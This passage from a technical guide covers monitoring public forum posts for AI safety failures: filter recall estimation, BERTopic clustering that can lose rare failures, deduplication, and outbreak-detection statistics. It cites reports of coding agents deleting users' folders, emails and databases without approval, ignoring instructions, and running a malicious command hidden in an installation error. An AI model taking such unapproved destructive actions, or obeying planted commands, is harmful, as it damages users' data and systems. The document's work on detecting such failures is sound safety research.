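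The researchers tested the classifier on 100 randomly chosen posts that contained none of the keywords. Its F1 score, averaged over security and non-security posts, was 0.89 out of 1. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives and ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.79. The researchers later read a larger sample of the results and found 116 false positives (13.3%), so precision was about 87%.

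Recall is less certain because only 18 of the 100 test posts concerned security, so each one accounts for 5.6 percentage points of recall. A classifier that found 16 of the 18 would have a measured recall of 89%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 99%.

Language models given only instructions and six examples did much worse, with a best Matthews coefficient of 0.48. But these were open-weight models released no later than early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

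The 14% is a poor estimate of the base rate of safety-relevant failures because Nguyen and colleagues count as a security issue any malicious or accidental condition that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Under that definition, a crash caused by an unrecognised file type qualifies. Such incompatibilities appeared in 34.5% of the 753 posts they analysed in detail, while problems with a model's output, including malicious code and faulty content filters, appeared in 10.8%. A safety monitor could start with this classifier but would have to discard many of the posts it selects.

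The gap between keywords and classifier is probably wider still for safety failures, which have no vocabulary as established as that of security.

### Recall in a sample of 100 Reddit posts

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, applied a language model to a much larger collection of posts. They first labelled 124 posts as describing AI harm or not, and used them to write instructions for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. They ran the model on a sample from all active Reddit communities over 60 days and selected the 1,000 communities with the highest share of posts describing harm. After labelling another 310 posts and revising the instructions, they applied the model to 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It flagged 575,000, which were later sorted into categories the model had built from the posts.

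The definition of harm is broad. It includes hypothetical dangers if the poster clearly expresses distress, but excludes complaints about account access and posts that mention "bots" without referring to AI. Later sorting placed 45% of the flagged posts in a category for user frustration, often alongside another harm. The collection also includes serious failures. In one post, a coding agent ran a malicious command hidden in an installation error, which gave an attacker access to the user's computer.

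To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts. Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70, which means that 35 of the 50 flagged posts were relevant. They also report a recall of 0.97, which corresponds to 35 of 36 relevant posts, so one relevant post must have been among the 50 unflagged ones. The reported accuracy of 0.84 matches these counts, with 35 correct flags and 49 correct rejections out of 100 posts.

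The precision figure carries over to the whole collection, but the recall figure does not. The test used equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, whereas the collection has nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. The researchers' cost table lists 5,754,505 classified posts and 574,761 that went on to the next stage, which leaves 5,179,744 unflagged. Scaling the sample up gives:

- relevant posts that the filter flagged: 35/50 × 574,761 ≈ 402,000
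- relevant posts that it missed: 1/50 × 5,179,744 ≈ 104,000
- recall: 402,000 ÷ (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.80

The single miss in the sample therefore represents about 104,000 posts, but that estimate is very uncertain. When one post in 50 is relevant, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.05% to 10.7%. The filter could therefore have missed anywhere from about 2,600 to 550,000 relevant posts, which puts its recall between 0.42 and 0.99. The precision figure also rests on 50 posts, and its uncertainty widens the range further. The filter may well be as good as the researchers believe, but the test cannot rule out that it misses more than half of the relevant posts.

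The same figures imply a base rate of about 9% for AI harm in this collection. That is higher than the rate for coding agents because the researchers chose the communities with the most harm posts and defined harm broadly.

The two researchers agreed on 90 of the 100 posts, with a kappa of 0.78. These figures are more informative than usual because they measure agreement on whether a post is relevant at all. However, the researchers were judging whether the model's labels were correct, so they already knew its answers, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it.

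### The effect of a minimum length

Rowe and colleagues excluded posts of fewer than 50 words, and their count of 5.7 million posts probably already reflects this. Their cost table lists 5,754,505 posts as classified by the model, although their description of the method suggests that they collected 5.7 million posts and removed the short ones before running the filter. If the count does include short posts, the correction would be modest. For example, if a fifth of the 5.75 million were short, about 4.03 million unflagged posts would remain, the estimated number of misses would fall to 81,000, and recall would rise from 0.80 to 0.83.

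The recall of 0.80 applies only to posts of at least 50 words. Anyone who wants to know what share of all relevant posts the monitor finds has to count relevant shorter posts as misses. For example, if the 50-word minimum had removed two million posts and 5% of them were relevant, there would be 100,000 more misses and recall would drop to 0.66. The two million and the 5% are invented, because the researchers do not report how many posts the minimum removed.

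A minimum post length is risky for a monitor of coding agents because short posts can report severe failures. For example, "Claude deleted my home folder and I never approved it. Can I get it back?" has only 15 words. Short posts contain less to investigate, but the replies may supply the details, and several such posts in one week could be the first sign of a new fault. Having the model read them would also cost little, since classifying all 5.75 million Reddit posts cost $2,632, less than 50 cents per 1,000.

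### Sampling the posts that the filter rejects

A monitor can estimate its recall only if someone regularly reads posts that the filter did not flag. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a period and count the flagged posts, the unflagged posts, and those removed earlier for their length, tag or forum section.
2. Draw a random sample from each group and mix the samples, so that the readers do not know which posts the filter flagged.
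3. Have two people label every post independently and settle their disagreements.
4. For each group, multiply the share of relevant posts in the sample by the size of the group. Recall is the estimated number of relevant flagged posts divided by the estimated number of relevant posts in all groups.

The number of unflagged posts that readers need to check depends on the recall they have to demonstrate. Suppose the monitor collects 10,000 posts in a month and flags 400, of which 280 are relevant. For recall to be at least 80%, it can have missed at most 70 relevant posts among the 9,600 it didn't flag, or 0.73%. If readers find no relevant posts in a random sample of n unflagged posts, they can be 95% confident that the true share among all unflagged posts is below about 3/n. They therefore need to read about 410 and find no relevant ones, or about 650 if they want to allow for one. The 50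 posts in the Reddit test would have been too few to show 80% recall in this example, even if none had been relevant.

Readers can save time by concentrating on the posts most likely to be misses. In a vote among three models, like the one Al Hasan and Biswas used, these near misses are the posts that one model flagged and two rejected. Say 600 of the 9,600 unflagged posts are near misses and all three models rejected the other 9,000. The readers check 200 near misses and find 10 relevant posts, each of which stands for three, making 30. They check 300 of the others and find one, which stands for 30. The estimated total is 60 missed posts. With 280 relevant posts among those flagged, recall is 280 ÷ 340, or 82%. Counting only the 11 misses the readers found would overstate recall at 96%.

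The one relevant post among the 300 is still a weak basis for an estimate. The true number in that group of 9,000 could be anywhere from almost none to about 165, so any extra reading time should go to that group. Results from several months can be pooled as long as the filter has stayed the same. If the model or its instructions change, a new sample is needed because the old recall figure applies only to the old filter.

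A filter can miss a new type of failure even when its overall recall has been measured well. If five posts among the 9,600 describe a new failure, a random sample of 300 has only about a 15% chance of including any of them. The operator can test for this by running the filter on known failures, such as issue 8549, and on versions rewritten as a confused user might put them, without words like "unauthorised" or "safety". If the filter rejects the rewritten versions, its instructions need changing, whatever its overall recall.

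## Grouping posts into topics without losing rare failures

After filtering, a monitor must identify which posts describe the same failure. Thirty people reporting one fault in one coding agent is a much stronger warning than thirty unrelated complaints. Topic models can group the posts automatically, but researchers designed them to find the main subjects of a large collection, and a new failure is usually one of the smallest subjects.

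### Latent Dirichlet allocation

In LDA, the method Barua and colleagues used on Stack Overflow, a post's mixture of topics and each topic's word probabilities combine in a simple sum:

probability of a word in a post = sum over all topics of (the topic's share of the post × the word's probability in that topic)

Suppose a post is 70% about file handling and 30% about agents, and "deleted" makes up 2% of the words in the first topic and 1% in the second. Under the model, the expected share of "deleted" in the post is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 1% = 1.7%. The user supplies only the posts and the number of topics. The algorithm starts with random guesses for the topic shares in each post and the word shares in each topic, then adjusts them until they fit the posts well.

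Two runs on the same posts can produce different topics because the starting point is random. *No Pattern, No Recognition* (2022), a survey of text clustering and topic modelling, warns that some algorithms are sensitive to their starting conditions and may give disappointing results after a poor start. If a topic about deleted files appears in one run and not in the next, its absence is weak evidence that agents have stopped deleting files.

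LDA also ignores word order, so it treats "the guardrail blocked the agent" and "the agent blocked the guardrail" as identical. It has no way to mark a post as unlike the rest, so with the number of topics fixed at 40, it represents a post about an entirely new failure as a mixture of those 40.

### BERTopic step by step

Many recent studies instead use BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022), which combines separate components. It groups whole posts by meaning, then looks for the words that describe each group.

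The first step is embedding, in which a language model converts each post into a list of several hundred numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, "The agent wiped my folder" and "Claude erased my directory" should get similar lists even though they share almost no words.

The second step is dimension reduction. When each post has hundreds of coordinates, its nearest neighbour is not much closer than the farthest post, which makes dense groups hard to find. BERTopic therefore uses the UMAP algorithm to compress each post's coordinates to a few numbers while keeping neighbouring posts close together where possible.

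The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for dense groups. Roughly, it links all posts within a certain distance of each other and gradually shortens that distance, so that one large group breaks into pieces. A piece counts as a new group only if it has at least a minimum number of posts, the minimum cluster size. HDBSCAN treats a smaller piece as stray posts that have dropped off the larger group. It keeps the groups that hold together over the widest range of distances and puts all other posts in an outlier cluster, labeled −1.

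Finally, BERTopic finds the words that distinguish each group, using a formula called class-based TF-IDF:

weight of a word in a group = (uses of the word in the group) × log(1 + A ÷ uses of the word in all groups)

Here A is the average number of words per group. Take two groups of 1,000 words each, one about deleted files and the other about API errors. "Deleted" occurs 20 times in the first group and never in the second. "Error" occurs 20 times in the first and 80 times in the second. With natural logarithms, the weights in the first group are:

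- "deleted": 20 × log(1 + 1,000/20) ≈ 79
- "error": 20 × log(1 + 1,000/100) ≈ 48

Both words are equally frequent in the first group, but "deleted" ranks higher because it is rarer elsewhere.

*Experiments on Generalizability of BERTopic on Multi-Domain Short Text* (de Groot, Aliannejadi and Haas, 2022) compared BERTopic with LDA on 62,522 comments from university course evaluations. BERTopic scored 0.091 and LDA 0.031 on coherence, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when a topic's main words often occur together. But HDBSCAN had labelled about 74% of the comments as outliers, so BERTopic's topics covered only about a quarter of them. The researchers note that no standard measure of topic quality accounts for outliers.

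### Seventeen topics on the OpenAI forum

Alam and colleagues applied BERTopic to 26,474 posts from the OpenAI Developer Forum and found 17 topics. These ranged in size from 10,213 posts on "API Usage and Error Handling" to 345 on passing parameters to functions. Others covered subjects such as token limits, plugins, image generation and file uploads, but none of the 17 was about safety. The researchers did include ethics as one of eight question types in a separate classification.

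The forum may have contained safety failures even though no safety topic emerged. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed failures in 3.3% of coding-agent issues. If the forum had the same rate and mix of failures, it would have contained about 874 such posts, including 214 about destructive operations, 70 about leaked secrets and 19 about false refusals. Each of these three groups would have been smaller than the smallest topic that Alam and colleagues reported. Only instruction violations, with about 353 posts, would have exceeded it, and even those would probably have been scattered across topics, because embeddings reflect everything a post is about. For example, a post about an agent that ignored an instruction while uploading a file looks much like other posts about uploading files.

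The largest topic may be a collection of posts that fit no topic. Alam and colleagues explain that BERTopic labels such posts −1, but they then write that, because they had cleaned the text thoroughly, "our main topic begins with the label -1". Cleaning cannot turn the outlier cluster into an ordinary topic, because HDBSCAN gives a post that label when it lies outside every dense group, however tidy its wording.

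The largest "topic" on each site therefore probably consists mostly of posts that the algorithm could not group. The paper does not say so, but several details support this inference. The 17 forum topics add up to exactly 26,474 posts and the nine Stack Overflow topics to exactly 8,593, so the outliers must be among the named topics. The largest Stack Overflow topic, "LLM Ecosystem and Challenges", has keywords such as "use", "try", "error", "code" and "work", which could describe almost any programming question. The largest forum topic includes both "whisper" and "dall", which refer to a speech-recognition model and an image generator.

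The largest group holds 38.6% of the forum posts and 50.6% of the Stack Overflow posts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network on which only AI agents post, reports similar shares for its outlier cluster, where HDBSCAN initially put 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts.

| Collection | Share in the outlier cluster | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Student comments (de Groot and colleagues) | About 74% | Tried another clustering algorithm |
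| AI agents' comments (*What Do AI Agents Talk About?*) | 39.7% | Moved each comment to the nearest topic |
| AI agents' posts (same study) | 49.9% | Moved each post to the nearest topic |
| OpenAI forum (Alam and colleagues) | 38.6%, inferred | Named it "API Usage and Error Handling" |
| Stack Overflow (same study) | 50.6%, inferred | Named it "LLM Ecosystem and Challenges" |

The inference is stronger for Stack Overflow than for the forum, because the researchers mention the label −1 when describing their Stack Overflow analysis and say only that they followed a similar approach on the forum. They might also have moved outliers to the nearest topic, as the study of AI agents did, but they don't describe doing so.

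If the inference is right, API usage appears to be the forum's most discussed subject partly because of how the posts were clustered. For a safety monitor, the more serious problem is that more than a third of the posts would be grouped under a title that doesn't indicate their content.

Reading a few posts from the group would probably not have revealed a rare failure either. Three of the researchers named each topic after looking at its 20 main keywords and at least 30 random posts. If 30 of the 10,213 posts in the largest group described the same new failure, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8% chance of including any of them. The keywords would not have helped, because even if each of those 30 posts used the word "deleted" twice, that would add only 60 uses to a group of perhaps a million words.

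### How a failure with 30 posts disappears

A new failure with 30 posts cannot form its own topic if the minimum cluster size is 50. HDBSCAN will either leave the posts inside a larger neighbouring group or label them as noise (−1). Alam and colleagues do not report the minimum they used, but it was probably far above 30, since none of their 17 topics has fewer than 345 posts.

Lowering the minimum helps only if the posts lie close together, and posts about a new failure often don't. The fault has no agreed name yet, so one developer might describe a missing folder, another a strange command in a log, and a third might ask how to restore a backup. The posts may also be short, and de Groot and colleagues found that BERTopic's coherence fell from 0.080 on longer news texts to −0.065 on short ones.

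Text cleaning can make related posts less similar or remove the part that matters. Alam and colleagues deleted code snippets from the Stack Overflow posts, and punctuation, symbols and numbers from the forum posts. They also removed common words using a standard list from NLTK, a programming library. That list includes "no" and "not", so "I did not approve the deletion" loses the word that makes it a safety report. Such cleaning helps LDA, which only counts words, but BERTopic uses embedding models, which were built for complete sentences. A monitor that uses BERTopic should remove secrets and personal data and otherwise leave the text unchanged.

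A small topic that does form can still be lost when someone reduces the number of topics. In the procedure Grootendorst describes, BERTopic repeatedly merges the least common topic with the most similar one until the requested number remains. The rarest failure is therefore the first to lose its own topic. According to BERTopic's documentation, this can merge topics that are not very similar, because the program picks the closest match available. An automatic setting avoids this by leaving topics separate if nothing resembles them.

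K-means, a common way to get rid of outliers, sorts all posts into a fixed number of groups, but it does not solve the problem. When de Groot and colleagues used it, no outliers remained, but coherence fell from 0.091 with HDBSCAN to 0.032. The comparison slightly favors HDBSCAN, which could leave out the hardest 74% of comments while k-means had to place them all. Even so, k-means would assign the 30 posts to the nearest large groups.

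The other option is to keep HDBSCAN and then move each outlier to the nearest topic, as *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* did. The resulting table has no −1 row for outliers, but half of the posts in it were outliers before this step, and readers can no longer tell which ones. A monitor that uses this step should keep each post's original label in a separate field.

### Keeping rare failures visible

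The most effective remedy is to filter posts before clustering them. Suppose a monitor collects 10,000 posts in a month, 30 of them about a new failure, and its filter flags 400 posts, including 24 of the 30. The new failure makes up 0.3% of the collected posts but 6% of the flagged ones. The filter removes most posts about the subjects that dominated the forum study, such as malformed API requests. It also removes 6 posts about the new failure, so the filter's recall limits how well this method works.

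It also helps to cluster descriptions of the failure rather than full posts. An embedding of a full post mixes the failure with the programming language, the project and the poster's theories about the cause. Many embedding models also cut off text beyond a fixed length, so they can miss the description of the failure if it follows a long log. Rowe and colleagues had a language model write a two- or three-sentence summary of the harm in each Reddit post. Two researchers checked 100 summaries and judged that 93% described a harm that was in the post and 96% included the main one. Rowe and colleagues used the summaries to build categories, but the same kind of summary should also help group reports of similar deletions from very different projects.

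A minimum cluster size of five is practical for only 400 posts, but it would not be for a large unfiltered collection. *Does Documentation Matter?* (2024), a study of how practitioners choose open-source software, reports that a minimum of 20 produced a very large number of topics with very few sentences each, while too high a minimum grouped unrelated texts together. BERTopic's documentation uses 15 in its example. For safety monitoring, too many small groups are better than too few, because a person can merge two groups about the same failure in a minute but cannot see a group that the program never separated.

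The outliers deserve a second round of clustering on their own. In the first round, UMAP arranges all the posts at once, and the large subjects largely determine the layout. Repeating the dimension reduction and clustering on only the posts labelled −1 gives small groups among them a better chance of standing out. Changing the first round's settings until fewer outliers remain is less useful. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) analysed 1,140 BERTopic runs and concluded that a smaller outlier cluster mainly meant larger top topics. The evidence is mixed, because the paper's measure of imbalance rose with the size of the outlier cluster in one collection and fell with it in the other, but it is a reason to check where the former outliers went.

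A monitor should also compare each new post with known failures. For each failure, such as the agent that tried to erase a whole computer, the operator keeps a few typical posts and calculates how similar the new post's embedding is to theirs. Posts above a chosen similarity threshold go in that failure's file, even if there are only two that month. To set the threshold, the operator can hold back some posts about each known failure and check how many match. Recent versions of BERTopic can match posts to a list of known topics and cluster the rest in the same run. Matching finds repeats of known failures quickly and leaves fewer posts to search for new ones.

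Someone still has to read some of the remaining posts. Without a filter, a random sample of 300 posts from a group of 10,213 has about a 59% chance of including at least one of the 30 posts about a new failure, but only a 22% chance of including at least two, and a single odd post is easy to dismiss. With the filter, if half of the 400 flagged posts are outliers, one person can read those 200 in a working day at two minutes each.

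### Concepts extracted by a language model

Rowe and colleagues used a newer method in which a language model does the grouping directly. The model read each summary and listed its concepts as short phrases, such as "API token leaks" or "black box user experience". It then merged the resulting 1.6 million concepts in batches of 200, combining duplicates and different wordings of the same idea, and repeated this until about 43,000 remained.

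The researchers ranked these by number of posts and gave the 20,000 most frequent to the model in a single prompt. They asked for categories and subcategories, each with a definition covering its cause, its effect on users and how it differs from neighbouring categories. This produced 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The model then assigned each post to every category and subcategory that applied, provided it rated its certainty at 70% or more.

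This method has advantages over clustering, because a post can belong to several categories and each category has a written definition instead of a list of keywords. It is also cheap, at $39 to extract the concepts and another $127 to build the categories and assign posts to them. Two researchers checked 129 of the assignments, covering 60 posts, and judged 89% correct, although they agreed on only 72% before discussing their differences.

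Rare failures can still disappear, because the ranking discarded the least frequent 23,000 or so of the 43,000 merged concepts. The cut-off was probably low, and it was at most 80 mentions per concept, because 20,000 concepts with 80 mentions each would account for all 1.6 million mentions. The ranking may therefore have kept a failure with 30 posts, but it probably discarded one with three.

Batching makes such losses more likely. With 1.6 million concepts in batches of 200, the first round involved about 8,000 separate merges. "Agent deleted home folder" and "unapproved file removal" could land in different batches and stay separate in the next round too. Thirty posts might then be split into six concepts of five posts each, and all six would rank lower than a single combined concept.

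The last step, which groups 20,000 concepts into 47 subcategories, loses more detail. Each subcategory covers about 425 concepts on average, and even the smallest, on plagiarism and missing attribution, has 1,324 posts. "Runaway Autonomous Agent Actions and Infinite Loops" has 8,933, and it groups a new way of deleting files with agents that repeat the same step all night. Another 21,629 posts went into "Other", which serves the same purpose as BERTopic's outlier cluster and needs the same attention.

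This process can lose rare kinds of harm. Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue based on academic and other literature. Their categories fully covered 13 risks, partly covered eight, one of which includes weapons development, and missed three. The researchers found some posts on the missing subjects, but too few to form a category. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of everyday complaints on Reddit, but a safety monitor would want to see even a handful of posts about weapons.

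The categories may also come from only 12 of the 18 months of posts. Rowe and colleagues give an average of 4.89 concepts per post, which for 575,000 posts would be 2.8 million, not the reported 1.6 million. Their cost table also lists a 12-month collection of 326,745 posts, and 4.89 times that number is almost exactly 1.6 million. If the categories came from those posts alone, a failure that first appeared in the other six months had no influence on them, and the model could only place it in an existing category or in "Other".

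A monitor can use this method without the frequency ranking and keep all 43,000 concepts, each with the date it first appeared and links to its posts. An analyst can then read the newest concepts first, including those with two or three posts. The broad categories remain useful for monthly summaries.

### Testing whether a group is stable

Before investigating a group of posts, analysts should check that it also appears in other runs. According to the UMAP documentation, the algorithm uses randomness, so results can differ between runs, although the variation should ideally be small. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but another seed might still produce different groups.

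The variation can be large when the settings change too. In one set of 301 runs on Compton's larger collection, the outlier cluster contained between 41,846 and 62,180 sentences.

A simple test is to run the clustering 20 times with different seeds and follow the posts. For a group found in the first run, the analyst finds the most similar group in each of the other runs and calculates the overlap:

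overlap = posts in both groups ÷ posts in either group

If the original group has 24 posts, its best match has 26, and 20 posts are in both, the overlap is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. A group that reaches 0.6 or more in 18 of 20 runs is probably a real feature of the posts. One that does so in only three runs may still be worth reading, but its size should not go into a chart. The 0.6 threshold is a convention, and each monitor should adjust it after looking at some of its own groups.

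Compton proposes comparing topic names across runs instead, which is quicker but less informative because two groups can have the same leading words and contain different posts. A single score for the whole collection is even less useful here. If a 24-post group about a new failure breaks up while the other 376 posts stay where they were, 94% of the posts have not moved, so the overall score will be high even though the new failure no longer appears as a topic.

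The most direct test is to plant posts about an invented failure. The operator writes 30 posts, varying the wording, length and amount of detail as real users would. Near-identical posts would make the test too easy, because they cluster together under almost any settings. The operator adds the posts to a test copy of the collection and runs the whole process, from filter to topics. If the planted posts form one recognisable group, the operator repeats the test with 15 and then with five, stopping if they no longer form one. The smallest number that still forms a group is an estimate of the smallest failure that the monitor can reveal as a separate topic.

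Concept merging needs the same tests. Rowe and colleagues set their model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero to make runs reproducible. They leave comparisons of different models and prompts to future work. An operator can shuffle the concepts into different batches before merging, or merge them with a second model, and then check whether the planted failure survives.

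### Keeping topics comparable from month to month

BERTopic renumbers its topics in every run. If a monitor builds a new model each month, topic 7 may be about deleted files in March and billing in April, so a chart of topic 7 over time would combine unrelated subjects. Even a topic that keeps its subject can grow because the new model groups posts differently, without any increase in posts about that subject.

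To study change over time, Grootendorst fits one model to the entire collection, ignoring dates, and then recalculates each topic's words for each period. The counts in the formula come from that period alone, while the logarithm still uses the entire collection. The leading word of a topic on file operations might change from "upload" in March to "deleted" in May, and the change is visible because the topic itself stays the same. BERTopic can also average each period's word weights with those of the period before. This option should stay off for monitoring because it softens the sudden changes that matter most.

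Fitting one topic model to all the posts works for a historical study but not for live monitoring, because future posts don't exist yet. It would also make a test on past events unreliable, because the model would use posts written after those events. A model fitted to posts from January to December may sort the first three posts about a failure, which would have been outliers when they appeared in June, into a topic that exists only because the failure became common in October.

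A live monitor can instead fit a topic model to, say, the previous six months of posts and then freeze it. This includes freezing the embedding model, since a different one would change every distance between posts. Each new post joins an existing topic only if it is similar enough, and otherwise stays unassigned. At the end of the month, the operator clusters the unassigned posts. Any group that passes the stability test becomes a new topic with a permanent number and a start date. The operator then searches earlier months for posts that belong to it, so that the topic does not seem to begin on the day someone noticed it. The record should keep each post's original assignment and the date of that assignment, because they show what the operator could have known at the time.

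The frozen model will eventually become outdated as products change and users adopt new words for them. A growing share of unassigned posts is a good sign that it needs replacing. The operator should then run the old and new models on the same month of posts and record which old topics correspond to which new ones. If "file deletion" has 40 posts under the old model and 55 under the new one, the extra 15 come from the change of model. A chart that joins the two series without a note would make them look like a rise in failures.

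## Separating a new failure from ordinary changes in posting

A topic can gain posts without any new failure. When a forum gains members, most of its topics gain posts. A model release brings posts of every kind, from praise to billing complaints, because many people start using the same product at once. One dramatic case can also draw posts for weeks. In their study of AI misbehaviour reported on X, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 112 posts within 17 days about a single agent that had deleted a user's emails, which a monitor using raw counts would have recorded as 112 failures.

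The monitor should first merge duplicate reports, then compare the remaining count with a baseline of similar posts, and then test whether chance could explain the difference. If duplicates remain, the test would count one widely discussed event as many independent ones.

### Removing duplicate reports

Deduplication should merge posts about the same event but keep separate events apart, even when they involve the same fault. If a developer describes a deleted folder on GitHub and again on Reddit, the two posts should count as one report. If six developers each lose a folder, their posts should count as six, because six independent reports are much better evidence of a fault than one.

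Shaffer Shane and colleagues began with 895 posts that a language model had judged credible. They grouped posts whose short summaries shared enough words, which left 809 groups. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude and deleting data, if all the posts fell within 60 days and the wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 groups.

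The second step could merge separate incidents. If group A matched group B and B matched C, all three became one incident even when A and C were months apart. The researchers therefore inspected every group of three or more posts, and they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this review. One group held six posts about Claude deleting data between December and March. Each described a different loss, such as a mobile app's directory, a database or a set of user accounts, so the researchers split the group into six incidents. After all corrections, 698 incidents remained.

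One correction probably went too far. The researchers split five posts about Replit, a company that sells a coding agent, into five incidents, but by their own descriptions, two of these posts were later reports of events already on the list, and a third was a round-up of several companies' agents. Two or three extra incidents hardly matter among 698, but they would in a topic that averages four posts a week.

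On a developer forum, many duplicates are replies. A "me too" from someone who lost their own files is a new event, but a link to a news story about the first loss is not. The monitor should keep one record per event, with the earliest date, the number of posts and the number of people who saw the failure themselves. The test should use the number of events, and the number of posts can serve as a measure of attention.

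### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline assumes that a topic keeps its usual share of all posts:

expected posts = the topic's usual share × this week's total

Suppose that, after deduplication, a topic about deleted files averages 4 posts a week on a forum with 1,000 posts a week. This week the topic has 11 posts and the forum has 1,300. At its usual share of 0.4%, the topic would have 5.2 posts. The 11 posts are therefore 2.1 times the number expected for a week this busy, although they are 2.75 times the topic's weekly average.

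The result depends on which posts the deletion reports are compared with. If the 300 extra posts all come from users of a new coding agent, the whole forum is a poor baseline. Agents can delete files and chatbots rarely do, so the share of posts about deletions would rise simply because more posts were about agents. Reports of ordinary bugs in the same agents are a better baseline, since they also increase when more people use agents. But a release that fixes many ordinary bugs shrinks this baseline and makes deletions look more common. An operator can calculate the result with both baselines to see whether the alarm depends on the choice.

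### Testing one week's count

Even with no new failure, a topic that averages 5.2 posts will sometimes have 8 or 9. The Poisson model gives the chance of each count when posts arrive independently at a constant average rate:

chance of exactly k posts = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the expected number of posts and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With m = 5.2, the chances of 0 to 10 posts add up to 98.2%, so the chance of 11 or more is about 1.8%. An operator who ignored the forum's growth and used m = 4 would have got 0.3%, making the week look about six times as unusual as it was.

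The 1.8% is the chance of seeing this many posts if nothing has changed. Estimating the chance that nothing has changed also requires knowing how often real failures occur. A monitor that follows 50 such topics and raises an alarm at this level would raise an average of 0.9 false alarms a week (50 × 1.8%).

The calculation also treats the usual average as exact. If the average of 4 posts a week comes from only ten weeks of data, or 40 posts in all, the true average could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 5.4. At the top of that range, a week with 1,300 posts in total would bring 11 or more of these posts about one time in ten. A monitor with a short history is therefore likely to raise more false alarms than the formula predicts.

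### Posts that arrive in bursts

Forum posts seldom arrive independently. One person's complaint prompts others to write about their own, and a service outage affects many people on the same day. In a Poisson model, the variance of the counts (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. When posts cluster, the variance is larger than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that their daily incident counts had about 1.8 times the variation their Poisson model predicted, even after deduplication.

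With the same ratio, the variance in the weekly example would be 9.4 instead of 5.2. A negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation, gives a 5.9% chance of 11 or more posts, so fifty topics would produce about three false alarms a week. Under this model, 14 or more posts would be as unlikely as 11 or more were under the Poisson model.

Health agencies met this problem long ago in their counts of infectious diseases. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review of their methods, describes one that Farrington and colleagues introduced in 1996. It estimates the extra variation from past weeks and lets the expected count follow a trend:

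log(expected count in week t) = α + β × t

The method uses earlier data to estimate α, which sets the starting level, and β, which sets the growth rate. A forum monitor can add the logarithm of the week's total posts to the right-hand side of the equation, so that the trend describes the topic's share of posts. The review advises against using monthly counts when early detection is a goal.

If a failure spreads slowly over several months, a model with a trend term can fit the increase as normal growth and stop raising alarms about it. The operator should fit the trend on weeks before the suspected rise and leave out weeks that contained a confirmed failure.

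### Slow rises and cumulative sums

A weekly test can miss a small rise that lasts. Suppose the deletion topic is expected to get 5.2 posts a week and gets 8, 7, 9 and 8 in four successive weeks. A count of 9 or more would happen by chance in about 8% of weeks, so none of the four counts is unusual on its own.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

new sum = old sum + posts this week − expected posts − allowance

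If the result is below zero, the sum restarts at zero. The allowance stops small random excesses from building up and is often set to half the rise the operator wants to detect. With an allowance of 1.4 and an alarm limit of 5, the sum in the example goes to 1.4, 1.8, 4.2 and 5.6, which triggers an alarm in the fourth week. A lower limit would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

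Evidence from medicine does not favour one method for every purpose. *Lean back and wait for the alarm* tested six algorithms on hospital infections. The negative binomial CUSUM caught five of seven sporadic outbreaks, and the other five algorithms each caught all seven. The test counted an outbreak as caught only if the algorithm flagged its first time interval, which disadvantages a method that needs several intervals to build up a sum. In the simulations in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, another CUSUM method was among the most sensitive but raised too many false alarms. The methods with few false alarms missed most outbreaks, and the researchers concluded that no single method was reliable enough for a large surveillance system.

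A forum monitor can run a weekly test for sudden jumps alongside a CUSUM for slow rises. Two tests produce more false alarms than one, so each needs a stricter limit than it would alone. Past weeks with no known failure are the best guide for setting those limits.

### Watching many topics at once

Each additional topic is another chance for a false alarm. An operator could demand much stronger evidence for every topic, but would then miss more real failures. False discovery control instead limits the share of alarms that are false. The usual version is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

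1. For each topic, calculate the chance of a count at least as high as this week's if nothing has changed. This is its p-value.
2. Sort the topics from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Multiply each topic's rank by the acceptable share of false alarms and divide by the number of topics. This gives the topic's limit.
4. Find the last topic in the list whose p-value is within its limit. Raise an alarm for that topic and all those above it.

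With 50 topics and an acceptable share of 10%, the limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.0055 and 0.018, and all later ones exceed their limits. The first three topics trigger alarms. The fourth, the deletion topic with 11 posts, does not, because its p-value of 0.018 is above its limit of 0.008.

The share of each week's alarms that are false should average at most about 10% over many weeks, counting a week without alarms as zero. In a week when no topic has changed, the chance of any alarm is at most 10%. Both limits assume accurate p-values, so the operator has to account for overdispersion first. They also assume that the topics vary independently or tend to rise together, which a model release can violate by shifting attention from some topics to others.

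The smallest topics are hard for any such system to monitor. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* examined 2,304 diseases with at least eight years of data. For 1,345 of them, no algorithm could raise an alarm, because no four-week period contained five cases. Among the rest, diseases with baseline counts of 1 to 4 had the lowest false-positive rates but the most false positives in total, because there were so many of them.

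A rule that requires five cases in four weeks would also miss four reports of a dangerous new failure, so statistical alarms should not be the only way for a post to reach a human reader. Someone can read every post about a very severe outcome, however few there are, and use the statistical tests for common complaints that are too numerous to read in full.

### Whether one model attracts an unusual share of complaints

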